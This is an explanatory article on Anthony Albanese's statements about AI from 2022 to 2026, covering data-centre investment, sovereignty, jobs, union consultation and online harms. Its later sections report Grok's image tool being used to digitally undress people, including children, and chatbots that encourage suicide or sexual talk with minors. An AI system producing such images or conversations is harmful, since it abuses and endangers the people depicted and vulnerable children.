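# Anthony Albanese on artificial intelligence: his public statements on opportunity, jobs, risk and regulation, 2022–2026

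## Albanese's case that AI is an opportunity for Australia

Anthony Albanese has been Prime Minister of Australia since 23 May 2022. He leads the Australian Labor Party, a centre-left party that grew out of the trade unions, and won a second term in May 2025, when Labor took 94 seats after a long stretch behind in the polls (LabourList, *Labour conference 2025*, 2025). He was the first in his family to go to university and studied economics at the University of Sydney in the 1980s. When he started work at the Commonwealth Bank's campus branch, his first task was to persuade one in five customers to give up their paper passbooks and use cash machines. He told that story in his main speech on artificial intelligence, in July 2026, and it suits his position that the technology is coming anyway and Australia should take it up on its own terms.

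In Albanese's first term, Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, was responsible for AI. Three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, officials sent him an "urgent" briefing that called for a rapid response, according to Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023). Husic remained responsible for AI until 2025, when he lost his frontbench place in what Mizen (2026), in the *Australian Financial Review*, called a factional brawl. Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and the digital economy, then took over. All three have said many things about AI that Albanese has not.

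Anyone quoting Albanese also needs to distinguish transcripts from media releases, since his office publishes both. Transcripts are better evidence of how he puts the case, because they record what he said aloud, sometimes in answer to unwelcome questions. Releases contain prepared sentences, labelled "quotes attributable to", that he may never have spoken.

### Microsoft, 2023

Two statements from late 2023 show how he talked about AI in his first term. Both concerned Microsoft.

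On 23 October 2023, at the Australian embassy in Washington, Albanese welcomed Microsoft's plan to spend A$5 billion on cloud computing and AI in Australia. The money would take the company from 20 to 29 data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. In *Remarks at Microsoft announcement*, Albanese (2023) said countries could seize the opportunities to create jobs and growth, and that if Australia did not, other "countries will go past us". He praised the training, which included a data centre academy for 200 people in its first couple of years and a global skills program that would reach 300,000 Australians. He spent longest on cybersecurity, and named a major cyber event, alongside pandemic and war, as one of three threats to the economy.

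Albanese mentioned AI once in the speech, in the phrase "AI infrastructure". The rest of the speech could have been about any large investment in computing. The release for the same event, *Microsoft investment in Australian innovation*, includes three quotations from him, which cover skills, growth and cyber threats. None of them mentions AI or contains the word "seize".

In November he met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in San Francisco. He announced that public servants would test Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, from January to June 2024. The only direct quotation from him is in a release, *Australian Government collaboration with Microsoft on artificial intelligence*, in which he promised responsible use "without compromising on safety". Unlike his statement in Washington, this one made the government a user of AI as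 well as a host for it. The trial was small, though, and the release presented it as a way to learn.

### Amazon, Liverpool and Anthropic

Weeks after his re-election, Albanese appeared in Seattle with Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business (Albanese 2025, *Press conference*, transcript dated 14 June). Garman announced A$20 billion of spending on Australian data centres over five years, and called it the largest investment a global technology company had ever announced in the country. Albanese linked the investment to productivity, his declared priority for the new term. He said Australia had to "shape the future, rather than have the future shape us", a line he has used about AI ever since. He also wanted the country to "secure ourselves against its risks", but did not specify those risks in his opening remarks. His example of what AI could do for people outside work was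 a patient whose epileptic episodes had fallen from as many as three in a day to three in a year.

Amazon had already promised A$13.2 billion for 2023 to 2027, so only part of the A$20 billion was new. Riley, in *AWS cranks $20b into Australian AI data centre push*, put the increase at a little over A$7 billion and found few details behind it. Albanese nonetheless called the announcement a "huge vote of confidence" in the economy. He posted on X that Australia was taking up the AI revolution "the Australian way" (Farid, *Amazon to inject $20b into Australian 'AI revolution'*).

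Albanese was already making part of his later argument in Seattle. He told the Amazon audience that Australia had an advantage as a vast continent suited to solar and wind power, because global companies now consider how sustainable an investment is. Garman's plans included three new solar farms. In 2023 Albanese had used geography mainly to mean closeness to the markets of Asia, "the fastest growing region" in history, but by mid-2025 he also used it to mean sunlight and space.

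Albanese spoke about AI differently to his own side of politics. His *Address to UK Labour Conference* (2025), a long speech given in Liverpool on 28 September 2025, has two sentences on AI. He said that with AI transforming economies, Labour parties "must stand up for secure jobs and fair wages" and show that what Harold Wilson, Britain's Labour prime minister in the 1960s, called the "white heat of technology" could open new opportunities for working people. He did not mention investment or data centres. The passage is so short that it is only weak evidence, but in it he treats AI's benefits as something a government has to secure for workers, whereas in Seattle he had mostly thanked the company that was bringing them.

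The next large announcement was a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Albanese in Canberra on 1 April 2026 to complete it. Anthropic (2026) undertook to share what it learns about the capabilities and risks of new models with Australia's AI Safety Institute, take part in safety evaluations, and provide data on how Australians use AI at work. It also gave four research institutions A$3 million in credits for using Claude. On data centres, it said only that it was "exploring investments". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' ministerial briefing, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), put investment first among the government's aims for the meeting and managing AI's effects on the economy and society third.

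Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told the news agency AAP that safe Anthropic models would do little good if Google's and OpenAI's were not safe too. He wanted real public funding instead of a non-binding agreement. *'Better world'*, by Wong and Shteyman, reported his objections and quoted Amodei at length, but neither it nor Anthropic's announcement quotes Albanese. The memorandum is therefore evidence of what his government was seeking, but not of how he argued for it.

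### The argument of July 2026

Albanese developed the argument over about six weeks. In a June speech on the economy, he attacked the idea that Australia could close its factories and get by as "the last link in the global supply chain". That speech, *Australia's economic outlook 2026* (Albanese, 2026), was about manufacturing and fuel, and mentioned AI mainly as investment to capitalise on. On 5 July he told Labor's New South Wales conference that the world was "queuing up to invest" and that Australia, if it acted now, could "set the ground rules for AI", as Capital Brief's *'Australia can set the ground rules for AI'* reported. On 15 July he gave the full version at his old university, the University of Sydney (University of Sydney, 2026).

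He was also settling a dispute within his party. Inside Story described one group that wanted light regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and another that would rather have "put the whole thing in a box". Albanese argued that Australia could have both the investment and the rules, and that the rules would help attract the investment.

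In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese argued that no government can "turn back the clock, or press pause" on AI. A country that tried would lose the benefits and still face risks that others had created. He said AI needs physical resources to grow, even if its users don't see them: "It needs our land and energy and computing power to operate." Australia has room to build and sunlight for cheap renewable power. He also cited its critical minerals, reliable courts, stable democracy and membership of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Because companies want these advantages, he argued, Australia "can set the terms" for how AI arrives.

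He argued that this depended on Australia acting early and acting together. A government can bargain before a data centre is built, but it "cannot revisit this issue after companies have built whatever they want". If states, councils and firms each made their own deals, "others will write the rules". These were his reasons for the mandatory Australian Standards for AI that he announced in the speech, and for an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate them. He cited the ban on social media accounts for under-16s as proof that Australia could set a standard other countries follow.

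Finally, Albanese said Australia should use this bargaining power to gain more than "a short-term boom in capital expenditure and construction". He said the country could be "much more than a data warehouse for AI products made overseas", and that the aim was "designing it, making it, building the capability right here". Adapting his phrase from June, he warned against relegating workers to "the last link of the digital supply chain". In the same part of his argument, he said AI can create good jobs.

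Data centres do need land and power, and a government that controls planning approval can refuse both. But its bargaining power depends on how easily a company can go elsewhere, and Albanese said little about that. Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability* pointed out that Canada, Japan and Norway were also heavily promoting themselves as places to train American models, and that the AI companies were already planning their computing for 2027 and 2028. Bran Black, who heads the Business Council of Australia, agreed with Albanese that AI belonged at the centre of economic policy. In *The AI opportunity Australia needs to take*, Black (2026) warned that the wrong policy settings would not stop AI and would only push the investment away. Albanese partly conceded this when he said that legislating for every risk could mean missing out altogether.

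The third item on his list, computing power, is also odd. Unlike land and energy, it is mostly not Australia's to offer, since American companies design the chips and own most of the machines.

### What he means by sovereignty

The last step in Albanese's case, from hosting AI to making it, relies on "sovereignty", a word he uses in more than one way. In the speech he used it to warn about dependence, saying that a country that always relies on "someone else, somewhere else" will always be vulnerable. His example was the NBN, the national broadband network, which his government legislated to keep in public hands. He also praised Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, as something Australians built for themselves. Both the NBN and Medicare are publicly owned or run.

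That evening, on the ABC's *7.30*, Sarah Ferguson reminded Albanese that he wanted to do more than manage other people's investments. She said Canada was spending $2 billion on its own computing capacity and Britain was doing the same, and asked why Australia shouldn't do so with AI if the NBN was a good example of sovereign capability. In *Television interview*, Albanese replied that the government would be "managing what will overwhelmingly be private sector investment". Ferguson asked again why those countries were paying for capacity and Australia was not. "This will be all about sovereignty," he said, but Australia would get it "by having Australian standards and Australian rules around it". He then said large data centres would have to supply their own energy, pay for transmission and any extra water, and be built in a suitable place.

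When Albanese has to defend sovereignty, he uses the word to mean jurisdiction, with foreign companies owning the computers and Australian law governing them. That position is coherent, but his NBN example supports a different one, and he never said why Canada and Britain had chosen differently. None of the conditions he listed would give an Australian hospital or university a claim on the computers inside the building.

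Merchant (2026) offered a better answer to Ferguson in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre, arguing that Australia cannot buy its way to independence in AI. One estimate puts the cost of developing frontier models at around US$500 billion. The most detailed Australian proposal, for government-owned "AI factories", would cost up to A$5 billion and, in Merchant's view, would produce second-rate models at best. France and Canada have backed national champions that are falling further behind. Even a publicly owned data centre would run on American-designed chips. On this view, Ferguson's alternative would give Australia less sovereignty than it seems to.

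Merchant also accused the government of confusing data centres on Australian soil with control over them. The platform that gives public servants access to AI runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and Amazon will operate the country's Top Secret cloud. In June 2026, a month before Albanese's speech, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's strongest models, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for everybody. Rules about water or power lines would not have protected Australia's access. Merchant wanted the government to use the new standards to make American companies guarantee access to computing in return for permission to build. Her proposal applies Albanese's own premise, that the host can set terms, to access to computing, which is what Australia most needs.

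Others have made similar demands. Husic, by then a backbencher, had argued in February that foreign investment approval should require AI companies to give Australian businesses privileged access, and he also wanted public money for local AI. In September, International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) reported expert warnings about weak investment in domestic supercomputing. Local technology firms told a Senate committee that the government should buy from them even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). In November, a parliamentary committee backed more data centres but recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use (Telecompaper, *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). Reserving capacity would fall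 somewhere between Ferguson's public spending and Albanese's reliance on rules.

Albanese himself moved towards a narrower idea of "making" AI. At the Business Council's annual dinner on 25 August (MLex, *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license*, 2026), he said Australia could be "the infrastructure partner for our region". In *Address to the Business Council of Australia*, he argued that hosting the training of frontier models would bring in more of AI's economic value, technical capability and strategic influence. Training is the stage at which a company builds a model, so hosting it involves more than storing data, but the models would still belong to the companies that trained them. By September the government's cyber chief was pressing Anthropic and OpenAI to train models in Australia, Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported.

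On 10 November, while announcing a regulator for frontier AI companies, Albanese said AI offered "generational opportunities if we seize and shape them properly" (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). Six days later he promoted Australia's AI standards to South-East Asian leaders at a summit in the Philippines, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).

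On 20 November Donald Trump put the bargaining position under strain by threatening "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, replied that those companies had good reason not to keep everything in one country. But Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, said in Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) that if one press conference in Washington could put the whole data centre pipeline in doubt, "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease."

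The other difficulty was domestic and concerned land, the asset Albanese had been most confident about. A developer wants to build a data centre in regional Queensland with Anthropic as its main long-term tenant. Of almost 600 public submissions on the plan, 595 opposed it or asked for a delay, and two supported it outright. Trump has not said whether his tax would cover data centres that American companies rent rather than own.

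## Albanese on jobs, productivity and workers

Albanese's case for welcoming AI companies depends on how their products affect people's jobs once the building work is over. In a speech to business leaders in Sydney on 4 July 2025, two months after his re-election, Albanese (2025, *Australia's economic outlook*) said his government would use the right rules and investment in training to make AI "a contributor, not a competitor" and "an enabler of secure and fulfilling jobs, not a threat to them".

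InnovationAus' headline about the speech, *AI in Australia will 'create jobs, not take them'*, is stronger than what Albanese said. The quoted words are not in the published text. The headline is a forecast, whereas Albanese described something his government was "determined" to bring about.

Most of the speech was about productivity, the subject of an economic roundtable he was holding in Canberra that August. He said that with inflation down to 2.1%, the government's main task was now growth, and he wanted business to be its primary source again. He thought high-wage countries could return to manufacturing because "the most productive use of technology" would soon matter more than cheap labour. The roundtable was partly meant to give companies the skilled workers and confidence to adopt new technology. In an article published by Treasury (2025) the same month, the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers,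 wrote that the aim was to make workers, businesses and investors "beneficiaries, not victims" of change. Albanese did not explain in July why a company that needs fewer hours to do the same work would hire more people.

A year later, on 25 June 2026, a student asked Albanese a similar question at a conference of the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy forum (Doraisamy, 2026, *‘Some jobs that exist today will not exist in 10 years’ time’*). The student, who was finishing a commerce degree, said internships and graduate roles were already getting scarcer, and asked how he would protect jobs for young people who "did the right thing" and went to university.

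In *Question and answer*, Albanese told a student that some of today's jobs "will not exist in 10 years time". He said there would be new ones, "and the history is more jobs, if we get it right", so the issue was not just protecting the old ones. He gave the example of garbage collection. When he was growing up, players from his rugby league team worked on the bins to keep fit and because football paid badly, running behind the trucks and lifting the bins by hand. Machines do the lifting now, which he thought was plainly a good thing. He told the student to expect three or four careers, and said this kind of uncertainty was one reason voters were leaving the traditional parties.

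Albanese was candid about losses, but he did not address the question. The student wanted a first job, in the kind of office work that language models do well, whereas the footballers had a second job that was hard on the body. Later in the session Albanese mentioned 750,000 free places at TAFE, the public vocational colleges, but those places are of limited use to somebody about to finish a degree.

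Three weeks later, at the University of Sydney, he said he wanted AI to "support and create good jobs, not replace them". He closed with the story of persuading bank customers to use cash machines. His mother had encouraged him to take the job at the bank, he said, because it was publicly owned and the work looked safe for 30 years. Technology and economic change had since ended the idea of one job for life, he said, and today's students did not want one anyway, but they still needed "secure and fulfilling work". Albanese concluded that "we should not treat AI as a threat to good jobs" and must use it to help create them.

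The story works well for him politically because in it he is the junior employee who has to persuade the public to use the machine. It is weaker as evidence, because he did not say what happened to the counter staff, and by his own account the secure career his mother had in mind no longer exists.

### The argument and the objections to it

Put together, these statements make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

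1. New technology always changes jobs, and some disappear.
2. Earlier waves of technology created more jobs than they removed.
3. Government and workers can steer this one.
4. So Australia should treat AI as a means of creating good jobs.

People disagree about whether AI is comparable to earlier technologies such as the cash machine. When Albanese began to say on *7.30* that jobs change "with every form of new technology", Ferguson interrupted to say that AI was "not a new form of technology like another". She cited Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory and has compared AI to the discovery of fire. Albanese agreed that it was "incredibly significant, no question about that", but said it was also clear "that jobs will be created".

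He accepted the scale of the change but kept his conclusion. He gave no reason why something comparable to fire should affect jobs the way the cash machine did. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people plenty of others to move to, but the worry about AI is that it may learn the new tasks about as fast as people do.

Expert forecasts differ too widely to settle this. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations study that Albanese cited in his Sydney speech, shows the range. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, expects AI to heavily affect only 5% of jobs over ten years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose investment Albanese's government has been seeking, has said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Albanese's confidence is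 much closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to Amodei's.

Albanese's view has stronger support from history. Economists usually divide the effect of a new technology on work into three parts. It displaces people from tasks a machine can do. It raises productivity, which makes goods cheaper or better and so increases demand for the work people still do. It also creates new tasks. Jeff Borland and Michael Coelli, economists whom DEWR quotes, observed that in Australia the second and third effects have "consistently offset" the first. Most Americans work in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Albanese's speech of July 2025 did not explain that productivity gains add jobs when demand grows enough or enough new tasks appear. Whether that will happen with AI is an empirical question, and DEWR treats the net effect as ambiguous in theory.

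Even when a new technology creates more jobs than it destroys, it can do a lot of harm, because the people who lose the old jobs often don't get the new ones. Women's Agenda's *AI could unwind our women’s workforce participation rate* objected to arguing from history for this reason. Men hold nearly 70% of the jobs in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, but only 43.7% in the most exposed fifth, which includes many clerks, receptionists and accountants.

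Labor also has its own dissenting tradition. Barry Jones, later science minister in the Hawke government, argued in *Sleepers Wake!* (1982) that automation would significantly reduce employment. In the Inside Story essay *Sleepers awakening*, Thomas (2026) asked whether anyone could be sure Jones was wrong. If Jones was right, government would need to separate income from work, which Albanese's Sydney speech does not address. But his prediction has not been borne out in more than forty years, and 64% of Australians aged 15 and over now have a job, well above the average for the decade before COVID.

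The condition "if we get it right" depends mostly on the third premise. Thomas thought Albanese might be overestimating how much room Australia has to act, since nobody yet knows what AI agents will become and much depends on other countries. A more concrete difficulty is that the standards Albanese described in July cover data centres and artists' control over their work, but not employers' use of AI on their own staff. On that, he said only that the employment minister was "engaging with employers, workers and unions".

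Some of that work was under way before the speech. Papers that DEWR (2026) released under freedom of information law, including one dated 28 May, concern an AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, whose work included a review of existing workplace rules. A review may lead to new law, but the steering that Albanese's argument depends on had not yet reached the workplace when he spoke.

He also presented the conclusion as conditional at CEDA, but said on *7.30* that it was "clear" jobs would be created. AI will certainly create some jobs, but a much larger number could still disappear, which is what people are worried about.

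### The July 2026 labour market study

Albanese's main current evidence was the DEWR study, which the department's Office of the Chief Economist published on 8 July 2026, a week before his speech. He called it the first research of its kind by any government. He said it found that "while some roles are changing, graduate employment is high" and that software and tech jobs were growing.

The study consists of a set of general indicators, a statistical model, and a series of tests of whether the model's result holds up. It relies on scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, that estimate how far generative AI could automate each occupation. Filing clerks, keyboard operators and telemarketers score highest, while cleaners and handypersons score near the bottom. The study has no data on which employers actually use AI.

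DEWR found no sign of upheaval in the general indicators. Unemployment in February 2026 was 4.2%, lower than at any time in the decade before COVID. The mix of occupations was not changing unusually fast. Unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 was 5.4%, and 52.2% of employed young graduates were in degree-level occupations, slightly more than in late 2022. The main exception was hiring. Only 4.2% of workers had started with their employer in the previous three months, compared with an average of 5.1% before COVID, though higher interest rates could explain the drop.

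Employment grew more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI, rising by 5.6% between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. All of the weakness dates from the start of 2024, and by February 2026 employment in the exposed group was slightly lower than it had been two years earlier. Before COVID, the unemployment rate for people from these occupations was about 1.7 percentage points below that of the least exposed group. By November 2025 the gap was 0.2 points, the smallest in at least 20 years.

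Clerical work was shrinking as a share of employment long before ChatGPT, so these comparisons cannot show that AI is responsible. The statistical model is meant to address this. It uses quarterly figures for 355 occupations from February 2015 to February 2026 and allows for each occupation's usual size and for shocks that hit all of them at once. It tests whether the link between exposure and growth changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If clerical employment was already growing more slowly than carpentry employment, the model measures only a change in that gap.

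DEWR did find that, by February 2026, employment in an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above the average was about 2% lower than its earlier trend implied. Employment in such an occupation may still have risen, but by less than the trend implied. In quarter-by-quarter estimates, the relationship between exposure and employment was significantly negative in 6 of the 13 quarters after ChatGPT's release, and more clearly so in recent quarters. That would fit an effect that builds slowly as employers adopt better tools.

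The result held up in some checks but not others. DEWR re-ran the model 1,000 times on reshuffled sets of occupations, and the estimate was negative in just over 95% of them, so a few unusual occupations do not account for it. But the estimate shrank and lost statistical significance when the department left out the pandemic years. It also lost significance with an American set of exposure scores, and was close to zero with scores that Anthropic derived from how people use Claude. DEWR's main reason for caution is that the result depends on which scores are used. It called the finding an early indication of "some modest slowing" in highly exposed occupations, and said the evidence did not show large job losses.

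Albanese described the study mostly accurately, but selectively. Graduates are doing well on most of its measures. Employment of software and applications programmers, the largest software occupation, rose by 25% to 199,000, although there were fewer web developers and slightly fewer systems analysts. He called the analysis "real-time", but its data ended five months before he spoke. He also said that workforce participation was "at record highs", while Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister, wrote "near record highs" in her release. *Australia's labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI* (Rishworth, 2026) also reported the 5.6% and 9.5% figures, which Albanese left out, though he came closest to them when he said that "some roles are changing".

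Thomas noticed the omission two days after the speech. He called the analysis encouraging, but pointed out that it also suggests AI may already have harmed the labour market in the most exposed occupations. That is a fair reading as long as the harm is presented only as a possibility.

The study is also a poor answer to the student at CEDA. Its sample survey is too small to follow young people within particular occupations, so it cannot show whether junior commerce roles are disappearing. It does mention a working paper that uses linked government records and finds some signs of lower hiring among younger workers in exposed occupations. The study also covers the past, and DEWR said in the summary of *The AI and employment in Australia report* (2026) that it had designed the work to monitor current developments, not to forecast. According to Taylor (2026), in *Navigating Australia's AI-driven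 labour market*, Deloitte Access Economics expected in June that AI's effects on the labour market would become more noticeable over the next few years.

### Consulting workers

The Sydney speech came a week before Labor's national conference, where unions have considerable influence. Capital Brief called it one part sales pitch to investors, one part reassurance for artists and media owners, and "roughly three parts rebuttal to unions" who feared a hands-off approach. But Albanese did not commit to the unions' most specific request.

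The request came from the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union body, which has close ties to Labor. On *7.30*, Ferguson described it as enforceable agreements requiring businesses to consult workers before introducing AI, and asked whether Albanese supported that. He pointed to enterprise bargaining, in which an employer and its staff negotiate an agreement on pay and conditions. He said it encourages the two sides to work together, and added, "I don't sit in those negotiations". Ferguson asked whether workers should have a say in whether their workplace adopts a particular AI system. Albanese replied that the most successful businesses "bring their workforce with them". He said "AI is happening" when she asked what happens if the owners want AI and the workers don't.

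When pressed again, he said he was encouraging "constructive engagement". He said workers have an interest in shaping the change, "because if not, then they don't get a say". He also said that they should not be shut out of the discussion and that they gain when their employer does well, but he never said yes or no to the ACTU's proposal.

The two positions are fairly far apart. In bargaining, workers can ask for a clause on AI, but the employer can refuse it. The ACTU's proposal would require employers to consult workers before introducing an AI system. Albanese's observation about successful businesses does not resolve the difference, since companies that already bring their workforce along would lose little from this requirement, and the ACTU is worried about the companies that don't.

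Albanese's government has been willing to regulate workplaces. At the conference in Adelaide, he listed the laws it had passed, including a right to equal pay for people doing the same job on the same site, and announced a new court for workers whose employers underpay them. On AI, he promised "empowering workers, not replacing them" in *Delivering real change*, but did not promise them a right to be consulted. He also told delegates that Australia could not leave AI "up to companies or individuals to figure out on their own". That is hard to reconcile with his answer to Ferguson, which left the matter to employers and their staff.

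### Qantas and the other job cuts

On 10 November 2026 Qantas, Australia's largest airline, told staff it would cut 850 jobs in Australia. Gulf News' *Qantas to cut 850 jobs as it rushes to keep pace with AI* (2026) gave 2027 as the deadline. The first cuts are in finance, procurement, human resources and marketing, the sort of office functions with high exposure scores in the DEWR study.

Qantas's chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, gave AI as a main reason for the job cuts. In an email to staff, quoted in The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026), she called the scale and speed of change "unprecedented" and said "standing still is not an option for us". She also mentioned unwieldy back-office processes and a wish to be more efficient. But most of the work will move to India under a deal with the consulting company Accenture, and the Australian Services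 Union accused Qantas of using AI as an excuse to send jobs offshore.

The union has a point, because a job now done by somebody in India has not been eliminated by AI. Qantas's annual profit had also fallen by almost a fifth, to A$1.3 billion, in a year of very high fuel costs, so cheaper labour and a need to save money could explain much of the decision. Accenture and Qantas plan to redesign the work together, and AI may well mean that fewer people eventually do it. It is impossible to tell from what Hudson said how many of the 850 jobs that accounts for.

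In February, the union said Qantas managers had told it that AI would replace 30 head office roles, which Qantas denied, according to *Qantas denies replacing head office jobs with AI* (Croft, 2026). After Hudson spoke about AI in May, the union asked for an urgent meeting over what it called an "active programme of major workforce change". By then, Qantas had cut 400 head office roles that year, according to ch-aviation (2026).

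The ACTU put the 850 jobs in a wider pattern. Its same-day release, *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, said they came "off the back of sackings at NAB, ANZ and Canva", two of the country's biggest banks and a Sydney design software company. That sentence gives no numbers, dates or company explanations, so it is only the ACTU's claim about the cause. The ACTU also accused some big companies of using AI to cut jobs, intensify work and make jobs worse. The DEWR study did not measure the last two.

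Albanese announced his AI safety regulator that day, and the ACTU congratulated him on it. But the regulator is for companies that build frontier models, and Qantas only uses AI. Neither the ACTU's release nor The New Daily's report includes a response from him to the job cuts. Eight days later, Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity, spoke to ABC Radio Brisbane, with Qantas and AI among the listed subjects. He opened with the weak productivity growth of the past 10 to 15 years (Leigh, 2026, *Transcript*).

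Hudson told staff that individual outcomes were still open and that Qantas would consult the people affected, but the company had already signed the deal with Accenture.

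## Online harms, children and creative work

Albanese spoke of AI as a tool for abusing women well before he faced questions about jobs. On 1 May 2024 he chaired a meeting on violence against women of National Cabinet, which brings together the Prime Minister and the state and territory leaders. At the time, women were being killed by current or former partners at a rate of about one every four days. In *Press Conference, Sydney, Wednesday 1 May*, Albanese announced A$925 million over five years to help people leave violent partners and promised to "ban the creation and distribution of deepfake pornography", which uses AI to put real people into fake sexual images. When a journalist asked how hard it would be to police the internet, he said "we don't underestimate how difficult this is", but that online companies had to understand the consequences of "a free for all online".

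The law was narrower than Albanese had promised, at least as his ministers described it. In June an ABC presenter asked Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, whether a 14-year-old could go to jail for sharing an image. Dreyfus replied that the bill dealt with "non-consensual sharing" (*Radio interview*). *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, later described the offences in the same way. Neither account mentions a person who makes an image and keeps it, although Albanese had promised to ban creation as well.

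### Grok, January 2026

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, gained an "edit image" button. Cyber Daily's *Albanese calls Musk’s X, Grok ‘abhorrent’ for generation of sexual abuse material* (2026) reported complaints that the button let users remove the clothes from photographs of other people, including children. Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, put the peak at 6,000 bikini-related requests an hour in its release *AI Corporations Choosing Profit Over Safety as Abuse Images Proliferate* (2026).

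Official complaints were far fewer. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, said reports had gone "from almost none to several" in a couple of weeks. Giannini and Kidman reported in *PM slams X over ongoing AI sexploitation claims* that the regulator took no action on some reports of possible child abuse material because they fell short of the legal threshold for the most serious category. It was still assessing the reports of image-based abuse. The low number is a poor measure of the scale of the problem, since many people may not have known that the pictures existed.

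Albanese spoke about Grok on 10 January 2026, at the end of a briefing on bushfires and floods. By then, X had restricted Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, and Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had criticised the company. In *Doorstop*, Albanese (2026) said that using generative AI "to exploit or sexualize people without their consent" was "abhorrent", and that eSafety was looking into it. He called it another example of "social media not showing social responsibility". He announced no new measure. A spokesman for the communications minister had already condemned this use of AI in almost the same words, according to The Nightly's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner ‘deeply concerned’ by sexual images created by Grok*.

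Albanese blamed social media, which is odd because, although X spread the images, an AI product made them and its developers had chosen to let it. Critics also wanted more than condemnation. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, asked the government to act on her bill to criminalise AI child abuse apps. The podcast episode *How Elon Musk's Grok started undressing children*, published by The New Daily (2026), asked what Albanese was doing to protect children and whether the government should leave X.

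Anika Wells, the communications minister, gave a fuller answer eight months later, at a press conference with Albanese. She said people had asked her in January whether she could ban Grok, and that "we didn't have the ability to do that under the current laws". But eSafety had said in January that X and Grok already had to detect and remove child sexual exploitation material. The gap Wells described seems to concern images that are degrading but don't count as such material. Her example was a nudified photo of a teenager in a bikini.

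### The under-16 ban as a model for AI

Albanese said he announced the social media ban in September 2024 and met objections that it was too late to act and too hard to implement. In *Opening remarks, National Cabinet meeting*, he told state leaders that his Cabinet had adopted the plan and that it was "what parents want to see". The ban began on 10 December 2025. Companies must enforce it, and Albanese told a group of school students that companies that didn't make their best efforts faced fines of almost A$50 million. Children can still see much of social media without an account, and in *Protecting children in the Digital Age* he told an audience at the United Nations that the law would not cut "access to publicly available content". In *Remarks*, given at his official residence in Sydney, he called the ban "world-leading" and said he had never been prouder to be Prime Minister.

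Albanese used the social media ban to argue for early action on AI in his University of Sydney speech. He asked his audience to imagine "if the world had acted a decade ago", when people first grasped the risks of social media. "That is the opportunity – and the choice - we have now" with AI, he said. He accepted that AI was the bigger challenge, but thought Australia was "coming to the issue earlier" and had a geographic advantage because AI companies need places to build.

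The evidence Albanese has cited for the ban does not establish how good a precedent it is. In September 2026 he said "our action is working", that companies had removed or deactivated more than five million accounts, and that more than 20 countries were taking similar action. The account figure is a fair reply to critics who said the law would be too hard to implement. But one child can have several accounts or open a new one with a false age, and the figure does not measure whether children are sleeping better or bullying each other less. The number of countries shows that other governments like the idea, but is not evidence that it works.

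Albanese said on the same day that he was taking the law further to make it work as intended, so he evidently thought it had gaps. Nine months was too short to expect good evidence on mental health anyway. He has also defended the ban on the grounds that it starts conversations in families, "with government and the law as back-up". That may well be true, but almost any ban could be defended that way.

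The comparison with AI has bigger problems. A social media account belongs to one person, who is either under 16 or not, and a fairly small number of companies control most accounts, but AI has no equivalent arrangement. In the same speech, Albanese mentioned AI's use in universities, small business paperwork and cancer screening, and no single limit would suit all of these. The ban also pauses access for one age group, whereas he says no government can "press pause" on AI.

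Albanese was early on data centres that nobody had built yet. But by then his government had been legislating against sexual deepfakes for two years, and AI companies had already trained their models on large amounts of creative work. A government that acts early also knows less about which harms will matter. Albanese allowed for this when he said he wanted flexibility and would not try to legislate for every risk.

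Geography doesn't help the government much with these harms either. A company needs land and power to build a data centre in Australia, but it can offer a chatbot or a nudify app to an Australian teenager from servers anywhere. The government can use fines and control over access to Australian customers against that company, as it did against social media. The social media ban shows that large foreign companies will change a product for a market of Australia's size.

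### Chatbots and children

Albanese has said little about chatbots. He mentioned "the risks that chatbots pose to children" once in his Sydney speech, in a list of his ministers' work. The regulator had been much more specific the year before, when it introduced new rules for chatbots. It said that those that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations were a "clear and present danger" to children (The Star's *AI chatbots are ‘clear danger’ to kids, Australian watchdog says*, 2025). At the September 2026 press conference, Wells rather than Albanese gave the examples, including a chatbot advising a girl on how to live on 600 calories a day.

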